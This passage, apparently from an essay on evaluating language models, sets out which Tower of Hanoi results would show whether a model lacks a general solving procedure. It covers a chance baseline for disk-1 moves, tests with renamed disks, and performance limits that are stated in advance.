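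### Results that would show a missing procedure

The claim that a model lacks a general procedure needs its own predictions. Otherwise, critics of language models could count every failure as support for it.

Tower of Hanoi offers a precise test because a solver can get much of the solution right with very little knowledge. The shortest solution never moves the same disk twice in a row. Suppose a solver knows only this and guesses whenever it has a choice. After disk 1 moves, only one legal move doesn't move disk 1 again, so the solver always gets that move right. When disk 1 has to move, it can go to either of two pegs, so the solver is right half the time. Overall, it gets about 75% of individual moves right without knowing the method.

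The experimenter should therefore look separately at the 128 moves of disk 1 in the eight-disk solution. The prompt should give the rules, the position and the previous move, but not the method. If the model chooses the right peg about half the time, it does not know the method or cannot apply it. Adding the method to the prompt then helps separate these possibilities. If accuracy rises close to 100%, the model can apply the method but did not know it, or did not think to use it.

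The following results would be good evidence that a model solves small puzzles without a general procedure:

- It chooses the right peg for disk 1 nearly every time with seven disks but only half the time with eight, even though the positions match and each prompt asks for one move.
- Its accuracy falls sharply when the disks get new names, although the names have the same number of tokens and the model can copy them reliably.
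- It repeats a familiar solution after a change to the puzzle has made that solution wrong.
- It keeps making the same wrong choices at ordinary positions with a correct history, enough room and a clear prompt.

The last result is the strongest evidence when the errors occur at many positions and in several encodings. Errors at only one or two positions more likely mean that part of the procedure is faulty. Failure to solve the puzzle from random starting positions would also be weaker evidence, because the usual textbook method only covers starting with all the disks on one peg.

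The opposite results would count against the claim. If a model chooses the right peg more than 95% of the time at every size, with any names, and does not repeat the same errors, it has a general method even if it never completes a ten-disk puzzle. A model that made 95% of disk 1's moves correctly and every other move perfectly would solve only about 0.1% of eight-disk puzzles.

People who attribute a failure to a performance constraint should also say in advance which constraint they mean and how much accuracy should improve without it. If they blame the length of the reply, but the model does no better than chance when asked for only one move, they were wrong about the cause.
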